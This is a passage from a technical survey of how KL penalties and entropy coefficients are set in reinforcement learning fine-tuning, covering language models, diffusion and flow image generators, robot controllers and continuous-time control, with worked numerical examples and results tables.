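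KLQ uses the formula as its definition of $Q$. The log-ratios start at zero, and an extra output on the network predicts $V$. After the policy generates a response, KLQ computes a target for each token from the rewards that followed and the network's predictions, then reduces the squared difference between $Q$ and the target. Since $Q$ contains the policy's probabilities, this also trains the policy. Brown and colleagues prove that the updates match those of a modified PPO.

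Brown and colleagues tested KLQ with 1-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries and dialogue. KLQ earned about as much reward as PPO, and GPT-4o mini preferred its responses to PPO's at every penalty coefficient tested. Each comparison used only 32 prompts per data set, and the researchers call the experiments preliminary.

### Different prices for different tokens

Like *Se-DPO*, several recent methods penalize some tokens more than others. Two of them weight the penalty by the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when nearly all of it is on one.

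*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) found that high-entropy tokens are mainly words involved in reasoning, while most low-entropy tokens carry facts or complete a word. Facts should stay close to the original model, it argues, and reasoning needs room to explore. The method, Archer, sets separate KL and clipping rules for the two groups. (Clipping limits how much the policy gains from changing a token's probability in one round of updates.)

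*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also restrains low-entropy tokens, but to stop the policy from becoming too certain and losing variety. It varies the coefficient among these tokens according to how much they contribute to the loss of variety. The paper warns that excluding low-entropy tokens from training, as an earlier method did, could make training unstable.

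*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) sets each token's β according to the token's importance and the response's length. Tokens that are essential to the reasoning always keep the base β. Redundant tokens keep it until the response exceeds a length limit. Their β then drops to zero, and a new term lowers their probabilities, more strongly the further the response runs over the limit. The reference model might have generated the same redundant text, so a KL penalty would work against removing it.

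Under any of these rules, the penalty per nat of KL divergence depends on where the divergence occurs, so the base β alone does not give the effective coefficient.

### Dropping the penalty

Some recipes for training reasoning models use no reference penalty. *BFS-PO* (2026) describes DAPO, a successor to GRPO, as removing the KL term but keeping clipping, with separate upper and lower limits. Clipping compares the policy with the recent version that generated the responses, so it slows the policy's movement without pulling it back to the original model.

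*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) drops the penalty for simplicity and to save memory. GRPO had already removed PPO's value network, leaving the weights of the policy and the reference, and without a penalty training needs only the policy's. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) removes the penalty to avoid limiting the model's variety and to encourage exploration, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had added one partly to preserve variety. Both reasons can be valid, because a penalty discourages a policy from settling on one answer but also from trying answers that the reference rarely gives.

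The evidence on a zero coefficient is mixed. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO's error rose during training when β was zero and the reward came only at the end of each response, and that a penalty with β = 0.04 stabilised training. But those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty measured distance from the policy that had just generated the responses. The result therefore supports limiting how far the policy moves in each round of updates more than it supports keeping the policy close to an original model. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) varied GRPO's coefficient and found that performance did not steadily rise or fall with β.

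## The case for a penalty at each denoising step

A penalty at each denoising step is the practical choice for image generators because we can compute the probability of each step in a diffusion model but not the probability of the finished image. Language models don't have this limitation, since the probability of a whole response is as easy to compute as that of a single token. The per-step penalty also has theoretical support, because its sum over all steps limits how far the finished images can drift from the reference and stays nearly the same when the sampler takes finer steps.

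### Denoising as a decision process

*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) sets out a decision process that later methods also use. Generation starts from pure noise, $x_T$, and reaches the finished image, $x_0$, after $T$ steps. At each step, the state is the prompt $c$ and the current noisy image $x_t$. The action is the next image, $x_{t-1}$, which the policy draws from $\pi(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$. That image then becomes part of the next state. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is $r(x_0,c)$, the score of the finished image.

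Training multiplies this final score by the gradient of each step's log-probability and adds up the results. Fan and colleagues prove that this gives the correct gradient of the expected reward under mild smoothness conditions. So the reward part of training never needs the probability of the finished image, which a penalty on the finished image would require.

### Comparing steps instead of images

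Many chains of noisy images can end in the same picture, so the picture's probability is an integral over all of them:

$$\pi(x_0\mid c)=\int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;dx_{1:T}.$$

This integral has no known closed form. Fan and colleagues write that for images it would make sense to penalise only the marginal KL, the KL between the two models' distributions over final images. They cannot compute it, so they penalise each denoising step instead. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, describe the same substitution as the usual practice.

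A single step is much simpler. The policy and the reference each predict a mean for the next image, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of the same fixed size to both. The per-step KL is then

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_t,c)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_t,c)\big)=\frac{\lVert\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{2s_t^2},$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the two means and $s_t$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose that for one of the numbers that make up the image, the policy predicts 0.5, the reference predicts 0.4 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. That number contributes $0.01/0.08=0.125$ nats, and the per-step KL adds up such contributions over the whole image.

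Unlike K1 and K3, the Gaussian formula gives the exact KL for the current noisy image, so the only remaining randomness is in which noisy images the policy reaches. It also takes little compute, because it uses only the two predicted means. Its gradient pulls the policy's prediction toward the reference's, and the pull is stronger when the two are further apart.

The formula holds only if both models use the same amount of noise. Fan and colleagues ensure this by training the mean and keeping the noise fixed.

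### A bound on the finished images

The path KL is the KL over the whole chain of noisy images. Fan and colleagues prove that it is at least as large as the marginal KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\big)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_t,c)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_t,c)\big)\Big].$$

The proof starts from the fact that discarding information can never make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the KL over final images cannot exceed the KL over complete chains. The chain rule then turns the KL over complete chains into the sum on the right. The starting noise adds nothing to the sum because both models draw it from the same distribution.

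If the per-step KLs add up to 3 nats, the KL between the two models' distributions of finished images is at most 3 nats. But a KL of 3 nats between those distributions doesn't limit the per-step sum to 3 nats.

DPOK subtracts this sum from the reward, though it leaves one term out of the gradient to save computation. It also multiplies the reward by 10 and the summed KL by 0.01, so the effective coefficient is 0.001 per nat, a tenth of the reported β. Fan and colleagues lowered β to 0.001 for training on many prompts at once.

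### What the coefficient means at the optimum

In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, a 2024 tutorial, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues show that a penalty on the denoising path leads to the same best distribution of final images as a penalty on the final images alone, and that the earlier formula for the optimal policy still describes that distribution.

This is because the formula also applies when the output is the complete chain, so each chain's probability under the reference gains a factor of $\exp(r(x_0)/\beta)$. Chains that end in the same image have the same reward and therefore the same factor, so the image's total probability gains that factor too.

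When the penalty is summed over the denoising steps, β therefore means the same thing as it did for whole responses. If 10% of a generator's images pass a check and β is 0.5, the optimal pass rate is 45.1% regardless of how many denoising steps the sampler takes. This is the same rate as in the earlier text example.

This result requires a policy that can change the distribution of the starting noise as well as the steps. Uehara and colleagues allow this, but ordinary training does not. DPOK, for example, always starts from the same Gaussian. In an extreme case, suppose half of all starting noise leads to a cat and half to a dog, and the reference's steps have no randomness. With β = 1 and one extra unit of reward for dogs, the formula gives 73% dogs. A policy that can change the distribution of its starting noise reaches that figure, but one that can't stays at 50%, because any change to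 a step without randomness has an infinite KL. Real samplers add noise at every step, so the policy can do more to change the outcome after the start.

Zhang and colleagues also split the reward over the steps. Each step's advantage is how much the chosen next image raises the expected final reward if the pretrained model completes the rest. The objective for a step is this advantage minus λ times the per-step KL. The advantages along a chain add up to the final reward minus the reward expected at the start, so λ is on the same scale as β in the summed penalty. The two objectives can still have different optima, because each advantage is calculated as if fine-tuning left the later steps unchanged.

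In exchange, each step has a simple solution, in which the best distribution for the next image is the reference's distribution times $\exp(\text{advantage}/\lambda)$, up to a constant. Models trained separately for different rewards with the same λ can then be combined without more training. For example, one model may have learned to make attractive images and another to follow prompts closely. Raising each model's step distribution to the power of its reward's weight, then multiplying the results, gives the solution for the weighted mix of the two rewards. If both distributions are Gaussian with equal noise and the weights are equal, the combined mean is halfway between their means.

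### Finer steps along the same path

Many recent image generators are flow matching models, which predict a velocity $v$, the direction in which the noisy image should move, as time $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image). The usual sampler follows this velocity with no randomness after the starting noise. Reinforcement learning needs varied samples, and a step with only one possible outcome gives no useful KL penalty.

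Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, therefore add Gaussian noise at each step and adjust the direction of movement to compensate. In the limit of small steps, the distribution of noisy images at each time stays the same as before. For a step of length $\Delta t$ with noise level σ, the per-step KL is

$$\frac{\Delta t}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma(1-t)}{2t}+\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)^{2}\lVert v_\pi-v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 .$$

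A difference in velocity shifts the mean of the next image by $\Delta t\,\big(1+\sigma^2(1-t)/(2t)\big)$ times that difference, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2\Delta t$. The expression above follows from the same Gaussian formula as before, which divides the squared shift by twice the variance.

Halfway through denoising, at $t=0.5$, Liu and colleagues' settings give σ = 0.7. The bracket is $0.35+1.429=1.779$, and its square is 3.163. The factor in front of the squared velocity change is therefore 0.158 with ten equal steps ($\Delta t=0.1$) and 0.040 with 40 equal steps ($\Delta t=0.025$).

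| Steps from noise to image | Δt | Factor for one step at t = 0.5 | Steps in a tenth of the path | Approximate total factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.158 | 1 | 0.158 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 4 | 0.158 |

A step a quarter as long moves the mean a quarter as far, which divides the squared distance by 16. The variance of the noise falls to a quarter, so the KL also falls to a quarter. Four such steps therefore have about the same total KL as the one long step they replace. As the steps become finer, the sum approaches an integral over the path, whose value still depends on how much noise the sampler adds.

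Each additional token in a response is another chance to differ from the reference, whereas a finer denoising schedule produces the same image in smaller steps. A developer who sums the penalty over denoising steps can therefore switch from 10 steps to 40 without adjusting β much. Flow-GRPO's objective loses this advantage because it divides by the number of steps.

Liu and colleagues train with 10 steps and evaluate with 40. Ten noisy steps produce visible flaws, such as shifted colours and blurred details, but the images are still good enough to rank against each other, and training runs more than four times faster. The upper bound strictly applies only to images from the sampler used to measure the KL, so it is just a guide for the images that users see.

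### What happens without the penalty

Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the single prompt "A green colored rabbit", with a reward model called ImageReward that predicts human ratings. With the penalty, the policy scored well on both ImageReward and a separate measure of visual appeal. Without it, some rabbits had oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes.

Fan and colleagues also added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning, which learns from a fixed set of images weighted by their reward. This penalty improved visual appeal but generally lowered ImageReward scores. They suggest that this happened because supervised training measures the KL only on the fixed images, while reinforcement learning measures it on new images from the current policy. The chain rule supports this explanation, since the per-step KLs add up to the path KL only when the chains are sampled from the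 policy.

On 104 prompts from MS-COCO, DPOK raised ImageReward from 0.22 to 0.55 and left visual appeal almost unchanged (5.39 before training, 5.43 after). On 183 prompts from DrawBench, it raised ImageReward from 0.13 to 0.58. Neither result is compared with training without a penalty, so the evidence for the penalty's effect comes from one prompt.

*Flow-GRPO* has a broader comparison, in which Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks. GenEval prompts specify objects and their number, colours and positions, which a program checks with an object detector. In the text-rendering task, the model has to draw a sign with given words on it. The preference task uses PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of images. To check whether training had made the images worse in other ways, they generated images for DrawBench prompts and scored them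 with ImageReward and with DeQA, which measures flaws such as distortion.

| Training | β | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | 0 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | 0.04 | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | 0 | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | 0.04 | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
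| Preference | 0 | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| Preference | 0.01 | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

On GenEval the policy reached 0.95 with or without the penalty, but image quality fell sharply without it. With the penalty, the policy kept nearly all of the original quality. An object detector can count four giraffes in an ugly picture, so the reward did not penalize the loss of quality. Text rendering shows the same pattern with a smaller drop.

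In the preference task, removing the penalty did not reduce quality scores. Liu and colleagues think this is because PickScore overlaps with the measures they used to check quality. Images stayed varied with the penalty, but without it they converged on one style, and different starting noise gave almost the same picture. Liu and colleagues support this with example images but no numerical measure of diversity.

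The penalty slowed training, and some prompts still showed reward hacking. Liu and colleagues conclude that it does more than early stopping would, because with enough training the penalised policy reached the same high reward as the unpenalised one while keeping its image quality. Gao and colleagues found no such advantage for language models. The two findings do not directly conflict, because Gao and colleagues compared gold reward at a given KL, while Liu and colleagues compared image quality at a given task score.

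Liu and colleagues tuned β to keep the KL small and nearly constant during training. Their value of 0.04 is the same as in *DeepSeekMath*, but it multiplies an average over denoising steps rather than over tokens, so we can't tell from the matching values whether the two penalties are equally strong. The comparison is between a per-step penalty and no penalty, so it can't show that a penalty on final images would have done worse.

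### A penalty that preserves a robot's skill

The same mathematics applies to robot actions. In *FDPP* (2025), Chen, Jha and colleagues fine-tune controllers that start from noise and denoise it into a short sequence of actions. They use DPOK's upper bound because the KL between final action sequences is as hard to compute as the KL between final images.

In one simulated task, the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The pretrained controller had learned this from human demonstrations, and the new reward only encouraged keeping the robot's tip out of one corner of the workspace. With a small KL weight, the controller avoided the corner but became much worse at placing the block. With a large weight, its behaviour hardly changed. The final version succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 98% before fine-tuning, and took about twice as long because it had to go around the corner.

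The reward did not cover placing the block, so only the penalty protected that skill. Ziegler and colleagues similarly relied on their penalty to keep text coherent. In two block-stacking tasks, where the new preferences fitted the original goal, fine-tuning raised the success rate from 88% to 92% and 96%. The KL weight had a less regular effect in these tasks.

### Discrete flows

Some generators represent an image as a grid of tokens and change many tokens at each step. *dFlowGRPO* (Wan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) extends the per-step approach to these discrete flow models. The model picks each token's next value independently given the current grid, so the probability of a step is the product of the tokens' probabilities. The paper's main test model, FUDOKI, uses 576 tokens per image and generates each image in eight steps during training.

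The Gaussian formula does not apply to tokens, so the method estimates the KL from samples. It applies the K3 formula, $g-\log g-1$, to the geometric mean $g$ of the tokens' probability ratios. The geometric mean makes training more stable, but a step in which many tokens change in opposite directions can receive almost no penalty because the changes cancel. For example, if two tokens have log-ratios of +0.5 and −0.5, their geometric mean ratio is 1 and the estimated KL is zero. Applying the K3 formula to each token and averaging the results would give 0.128.

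The printed formula also compares the policy with the recent version that generated the samples, although the objective refers to the reference policy. Code that implemented the formula exactly would limit how far the policy moves in each round of updates, but it wouldn't keep the policy near the original model.

Wan and colleagues trained FUDOKI on GenEval without a KL penalty (β = 0) and with one (β = 0.01). Both runs improved at similar rates, from 0.61 to 0.93 after 3,300 training steps. The penalised model scored better on most other measures of image quality and preference. The penalty added little computation, with the first 100 updates taking 2.02 hours instead of 1.91.

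Training without the penalty did less damage here than in *Flow-GRPO*. When the model was trained on GenEval, five of the other scores improved and a measure of visual appeal fell only slightly. The two experiments differ in the base model, the number of steps and the limits on each update, so they don't show which of these protected image quality.

Training with the penalty on 60 kinds of object also raised the model's score on prompts about 20 other kinds, from 0.56 to 0.77. Wan and colleagues did not repeat this test without the penalty.

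### Masked diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model starts with a response made entirely of blanks, called masks, and fills in several tokens at each step. Wan and colleagues treat these models as a special case of discrete flows. For one step from $x_k$ to $x_{k+1}$, the probability ratio between two models is a product over the positions filled in that step:

$$\frac{\pi(x_{k+1}\mid x_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{k+1}\mid x_k)}=\prod_{d\ \text{filled}}\frac{\pi(x_{k+1}^{d}\mid x_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{k+1}^{d}\mid x_k)} .$$

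The derivation covers the case where both models use the same rule for choosing which positions to fill, so the rule cancels out of the KL. The per-step KL is then the expected sum of the KLs for the tokens filled in that step. Each action here is a denoising step, which is larger than a token and smaller than a response.

For these models, the number of steps matters even when the code sums the penalty. Suppose the reference answers "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability, and the policy answers "New York" 90% of the time. If the policy fills in one word at a time, the penalty is 0.368 nats for the first word and zero for the second, because the first word determines the second under both models. If it fills in both words in one step, it samples each word independently. The penalty is then 0.368 nats at each position, or 0.736 in total, and the distribution of texts also changes,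 with 18% of answers mixing the two names.

A penalty on the whole response has the same problem as a penalty on a finished image. The probability of the text is a sum over every order in which the model could have filled in the tokens. A response of only ten tokens, filled in one at a time, has more than 3.6 million possible orders. Wan and colleagues describe three ways around this.

The mean-field approximation predicts every token of the finished response from a fully masked response and multiplies the probabilities. It needs few passes through the network but ignores how the words depend on each other. In the example with one word filled at a time, the true log-ratio of "New York" is $\log(0.9/0.5)=0.588$. The mean-field approximation gives 1.176 because it includes the preference once for each word.

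A second group of methods uses the evidence lower bound (ELBO). They hide random parts of the finished response, measure how well the model predicts the hidden tokens, and combine the results into an estimate that, on average, is no higher than the response's true log-probability. This lets them treat the whole response as one action. One such method, ESPO, takes this sequence-level view and, like *dFlowGRPO*, uses a geometric mean over tokens. A log-ratio built this way is the difference between two lower bounds, one for the policy and one for the reference. It can be too high or too low, so a KL computed from it lacks the path KL's guarantee.

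The third group keeps the actual sequence of steps and uses the exact ratio above. The KL summed over those steps is an upper bound on the KL between finished texts, by the same proof as for images. But the code has to evaluate the model at the partly filled responses along the way.

On FUDOKI, Wan and colleagues compared their step-based method with two mean-field methods, one with a ratio for each token and one with a single ratio for the whole output. Both mean-field methods collapsed during training, while the step-based method kept improving. But FUDOKI does not start from masks, and none of these runs used a KL penalty. The result supports using the actual steps to learn from the reward in that kind of model, but it doesn't test the three approaches as ways to measure KL in a masked language model.

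## The case for fitting the coefficient to the action space

Supporters of whole-response, token-level and per-step penalties disagree about what one unit of penalty should cover, but all of them let a developer use a fixed β. Other researchers argue that no fixed β carries over between settings. Some rescale β according to the available actions, while others choose how far the policy should move and adjust β to match.

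In a single project, Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, even though they had scaled every reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a case in which nobody can work out the right coefficient in advance. For each token, a student model receives a reward equal to the change that reinforcement learning made to a teacher's log-probability for that token. This signal equals the teacher's reward divided by the teacher's β, plus a constant, according to the formula for the optimal policy. A teacher trained to its optimum with β = 0.01 therefore gives a signal ten times as large as one trained with β = 0.1, and there is no way to tell from the finished models which β the teacher had. The method instead adjusts the student's KL coefficient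 during training to keep it in balance with the signal.

### Dividing by the range

Much of the theory concerns entropy bonuses, which reward a policy for acting randomly. The coefficient on the bonus, called the temperature τ, plays the same role as β. *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) argues that a fixed τ regularises some states more than others. It measures this with the regulariser's range, the gap between its highest and lowest possible values in a given state. Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action and $\log|A|$ when it chooses evenly among $|A|$ actions, so its range is $\log|A|$. The range is 0.69 nats for two actions and 4.61 nats for 100.

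For example, suppose an agent starts in a state with two actions that earn the same reward. One ends the episode, and the other leads to a second state with $n$ actions, all of which earn nothing and end the episode. Because these $n$ actions are equally good, the agent chooses uniformly among them and receives an entropy bonus of $\tau\log n$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. This bonus is the only difference in value between the two routes, and it makes the agent $n$ times as likely to take the longer one. The agent therefore takes the direct route with probability $1/(n+1)$, which is 1% when $n=99$.

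Mohammadpour and colleagues replace τ with $\tau/\log|A|$ in each state. The bonus in the second state becomes $(\tau/\log n)\times\log n=\tau$ for any $n\geq 2$. The first state has two actions, so its temperature is $\tau/\log 2$, and an advantage of τ gives odds of 2 to 1 in favor of the detour. The chance of the direct action is now 1/3 for any such $n$. The detour keeps an advantage because the agent still earns a bonus for passing through a state where it can choose freely.

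### What changes with a KL penalty

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, treat the KL penalty as the more general tool and note that a uniform reference reproduces an entropy bonus "up to a constant". The constant matters here. If $U$ is the uniform distribution over the actions in a state and $H$ is the entropy, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,U)=\log|A|-H(\pi).$$

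A KL penalty with this reference is an entropy bonus minus $\tau\log|A|$. The subtraction changes nothing if every route passes through the same number of states with the same number of actions. In the detour example, it removes the bias. Under a KL penalty, the value of a state is

$$V=\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{Q(a)/\tau}\big],$$

where $Q(a)$ is the value of taking action $a$. All $n$ actions in the second state have $Q=0$, so $V=\tau\log\big(n\cdot\tfrac1n\cdot 1\big)=0$. The detour and the direct route are then worth the same, and a reference that is uniform over the first two actions gives each a chance of 1/2 for every $n$.

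*Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* lists this KL as having the same range as entropy, $\log|A|$. The range therefore can't be the whole cause of the bias, because entropy produces it and this KL does not.

The result depends on the reference. Suppose the reference instead gives equal probability to all $n+1$ complete routes, and so takes the direct action with probability $1/(n+1)$. Every route earns the same reward, so the KL penalty keeps the policy at the reference, and the probability of the direct action is again $1/(n+1)$. Unlike an entropy bonus, whose effect depends on the number of actions, a KL penalty depends on how the reference spreads its probability over them. If a language model's vocabulary gained ten interchangeable copies of a word, and the reference split the word's old probability among them, the optimal policy would use the word as often as before.

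In a second example from Mohammadpour and colleagues, one action leaves a state and $n$ others loop back to it. If every action has a reward of −2 and τ = 1, the chance of leaving on each turn is as follows.

| Number of loops | Entropy bonus | Entropy bonus, rescaled | KL to a uniform reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 8 | no solution | 0.90 | 0.88 |

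With eight loops, the entropy bonus outweighs the cost of moving, so the agent gains by circling forever. In problems like this, where only the agent's choices are random, rescaling guarantees a solution as long as every action costs more than τ. The KL penalty in the table has a solution for any positive cost, because it never rewards the agent for staying.

Rescaling by the range also fits language models poorly. The largest possible KL at a token comes from a policy that always picks the reference's least likely token. If the reference gives that token a probability of one in a billion, the range is 20.7 nats. The coefficient would depend on a token that neither model is likely to generate. Even with a uniform reference, where the range is $\log|A|$, vocabulary size would matter little, since the range is 10.8 nats for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and 12.5 for a vocabulary of 260,000. Treating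 a whole response of $T$ tokens as one action would multiply the range by $T$, so the rule would divide the penalty by length, much as GRPO does.

### Grids, robots and molecules

Mohammadpour and colleagues tested their rule on soft Q-learning, a method that learns action values with an entropy bonus. In their first test, an agent moves through an $n$-dimensional grid and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the far corner. With τ = 0.4, the standard method took very long to finish in more than six dimensions, while the rescaled one stayed fairly close to the shortest path.

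The agent can move up or down in each of $n$ dimensions, so it has $2n$ actions and can earn a bonus of at most $0.4\log(2n)$ per step. This maximum rises from 0.99 in six dimensions to 1.06 in seven, which explains the threshold, because in seven dimensions the bonus for moving at random exceeds the penalty for each step. After rescaling, the bonus is at most 0.4 in any number of dimensions.

On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots that learn to walk, balance and reach, rescaling with τ = 0.25 did not reduce test reward and often raised it. The paper reports these results only as learning curves. Every state in a given task has the same range of actions, so rescaling only gives the task a different fixed temperature. The experiment supports the formula as a way to choose a temperature without tuning, but a developer who tuned τ for each robot might do as well.

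Drug design is a better test because the number of actions changes from state to state. An agent builds molecules from fragments, aiming to find many different ones that a learned model predicts will react strongly with a target. An earlier study had left out soft Q-learning because it was unstable and favoured large molecules. Mohammadpour and colleagues attribute this to partly built molecules with many places to attach the next fragment, which attract the policy as the detour did. With rescaling, soft Q-learning had a higher median reward throughout training than both the standard version and a GFlowNet, a method designed to sample molecules in proportion to their reward. It also found many distinct high-scoring molecules. The paper again reports these results only as curves. The comparison does not include a KL penalty with a uniform reference, which would also remove the bonus for having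 many options.

### Making decisions more often

The right value of τ depends on the number of decisions as well as the number of actions. Suppose a robot works for ten seconds and earns a reward of 1 per second. It makes ten decisions per second, each with an entropy of 1 nat, and τ is 0.1. The entropy bonus adds up to 10, the same as the task reward. At 20 decisions per second, the bonus is 20 and the task reward is still 10. To keep the two equal, τ has to halve when the number of decisions per second doubles.

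Continuous-time theory scales the coefficient to the time between decisions. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) integrates both the reward and the entropy bonus over time, so the coefficient is measured in reward per nat per second. In *Discretization Error from Regularized Reinforcement Learning to Continuous-Time Stochastic Control*, Pham, Zhang and Zhu (2026) use the corresponding formula for an agent that acts every $h$ seconds, multiplying both the reward and the bonus by $h$. If $\lambda$ is the coefficient per second, the coefficient for one decision is $\lambda h$.

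Without this scaling, short steps make a policy nearly random. Jia and Zhou (2022), in *q-Learning in Continuous Time*, explain that an action lasting only an instant barely affects total reward, so the values of all actions become equal as steps shrink. They cite earlier experiments in which ordinary Q-learning was very sensitive to the step size and performed poorly with small steps. Suppose one action is better than another by 1 unit of reward per second. Over a step of 0.1 seconds the difference is 0.1, and a temperature of 0.1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1 in favor of the better action. Over 0.01 seconds the difference is 0.01, and the odds at the same temperature fall to 1.1 to 1. Jia and Zhou instead learn the advantage per second, which doesn't depend on the step size.

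Pham and colleagues go further and ask how λ itself should change. They prove that the learned policy falls short of the best possible one, measured without the bonus, by at most a constant times

$$\lambda|\ln\lambda|+\lambda^{-N}h|\ln h|,$$

where $N$ is the number of dimensions in the action. The first term is the cost of acting randomly and the second is the cost of acting only every $h$ seconds. If the bound is tight, the best choice is $\lambda=h^{1/(N+1)}$. For a one-dimensional action, cutting the step from 0.01 to 0.0025 seconds would lower λ from 0.1 to 0.05, and the coefficient per decision would fall by a factor of eight instead of four. This schedule treats the bonus as a temporary aid to exploration that should vanish in the limit. A KL penalty that guards against reward hacking has a different purpose, so the schedule does not apply directly to it.

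Whether a KL penalty needs the time correction depends on the reference policy. If a robot's policy and the reference policy have equal noise in their motor commands, and their mean commands differ by a fixed amount, each decision adds the same KL. Doubling the number of decisions then doubles the total, unless the noise variance also doubles.

By contrast, suppose the policy and the reference both decide when to flip a switch. *Ground States of Quantum Many Body Lattice Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) handles such choices by replacing action probabilities with transition rates, because the chance of acting within an infinitesimal time is zero. If the policy flips the switch twice per second on average and the reference once, the KL is 0.44 nats per second with ten decisions per second and 0.39 with 100. The total hardly changes because, although there are more decisions, each has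 a smaller chance of a flip under both models. Finer denoising steps leave the summed penalty nearly unchanged for a similar reason.

Robotics researchers often change the decision rate by repeating each action for several time steps. Repeating every action four times cuts the number of decisions to a quarter, and with it the number of chances to collect a per-decision bonus. But the decision rate also affects learning in other ways. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a trade-off in which frequent decisions allow a larger set of policies but require more data. *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options* (2022) treats the time between decisions as a major influence on performance. A drop in performance at a new decision rate is therefore weak evidence that the coefficient is wrong. Isolating the coefficient's effect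 would require comparing fixed and rescaled coefficients at each rate.

### Setting an entropy target

Instead of calculating a coefficient, a developer can choose the amount of randomness and let training find the coefficient that produces it. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, made this approach popular in robotics. They noticed that the right temperature depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and also changes as the policy improves. Their algorithm maximises reward while requiring an average entropy of at least $\bar H$. It adjusts the temperature α by minimising

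$$J(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)-\alpha\bar H\big]=\alpha\,(H(\pi)-\bar H).$$

This update raises the temperature α when entropy is below the target and lowers it when entropy is above. The target applies to entropy averaged over states, so the policy can be nearly certain where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere. Across the simulated benchmarks, adjusting α automatically worked about as well as tuning it for each task. A four-legged robot trained with the automatic version also learned to walk in about two hours of real-world training.

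The usual entropy target is minus the number of action dimensions, or −1 nat per dimension. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions because it depends on the units. A uniform choice over an interval of width $w$ has entropy $\log w$, so −1 nat corresponds to a width of 0.37. Converting a robot's acceleration commands from metres per second squared to feet per minute squared would add 9.4 nats of entropy per dimension without changing the robot's behaviour. The KL would stay the same, because the conversion affects the policy and the reference equally.

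The usual entropy target of −1 per dimension is too high when the allowed actions cover a small interval. An action between −0.005 and 0.005 has a maximum entropy of −4.6 nats, so no policy can reach −1, and α grows without limit. Mohammadpour and colleagues instead set the target a fixed fraction of the way from the lowest reasonable entropy to the highest. Their lowest is the entropy of a uniform distribution over an interval of width 0.001, and they choose a fraction of 0.77 to match the usual target for actions between −1 and 1. The targets per dimension for the action ranges in their experiments are as follows.

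| Allowed actions | Highest possible entropy | Usual target | Range-based target |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | −1.61 | −1 | −2.83 |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | −0.69 | −1 | −2.12 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.69 | −1 | −1.06 |
| −4 to 4 | 2.08 | −1 | 0.01 |

When the usual target could not be reached, the temperature became very high and learning failed. The two versions performed about the same when both targets gave extremely low temperatures.

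### Setting a KL target

The same idea works for distance from a reference. Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Regularization of Markov Decision Processes*, observe that a coefficient is hard to schedule because it is sensitive to the scale of the reward and to how the policy is parameterised. They find it more intuitive to require a divergence of at most ε and solve for the coefficient. For a KL limit on whole responses, the coefficient is the value of β that minimises

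$$\beta\varepsilon+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

In the earlier pass/fail task, where the reference passes 10% of the time, a KL limit of 0.41 nats gives β = 0.5 and a pass rate of 45%. If a pass earned 2 instead of 1, a fixed β of 0.5 would let the policy move 1.58 nats from the reference and pass 86% of the time. Under the KL limit, β would rise to 1 and the policy would stay the same.

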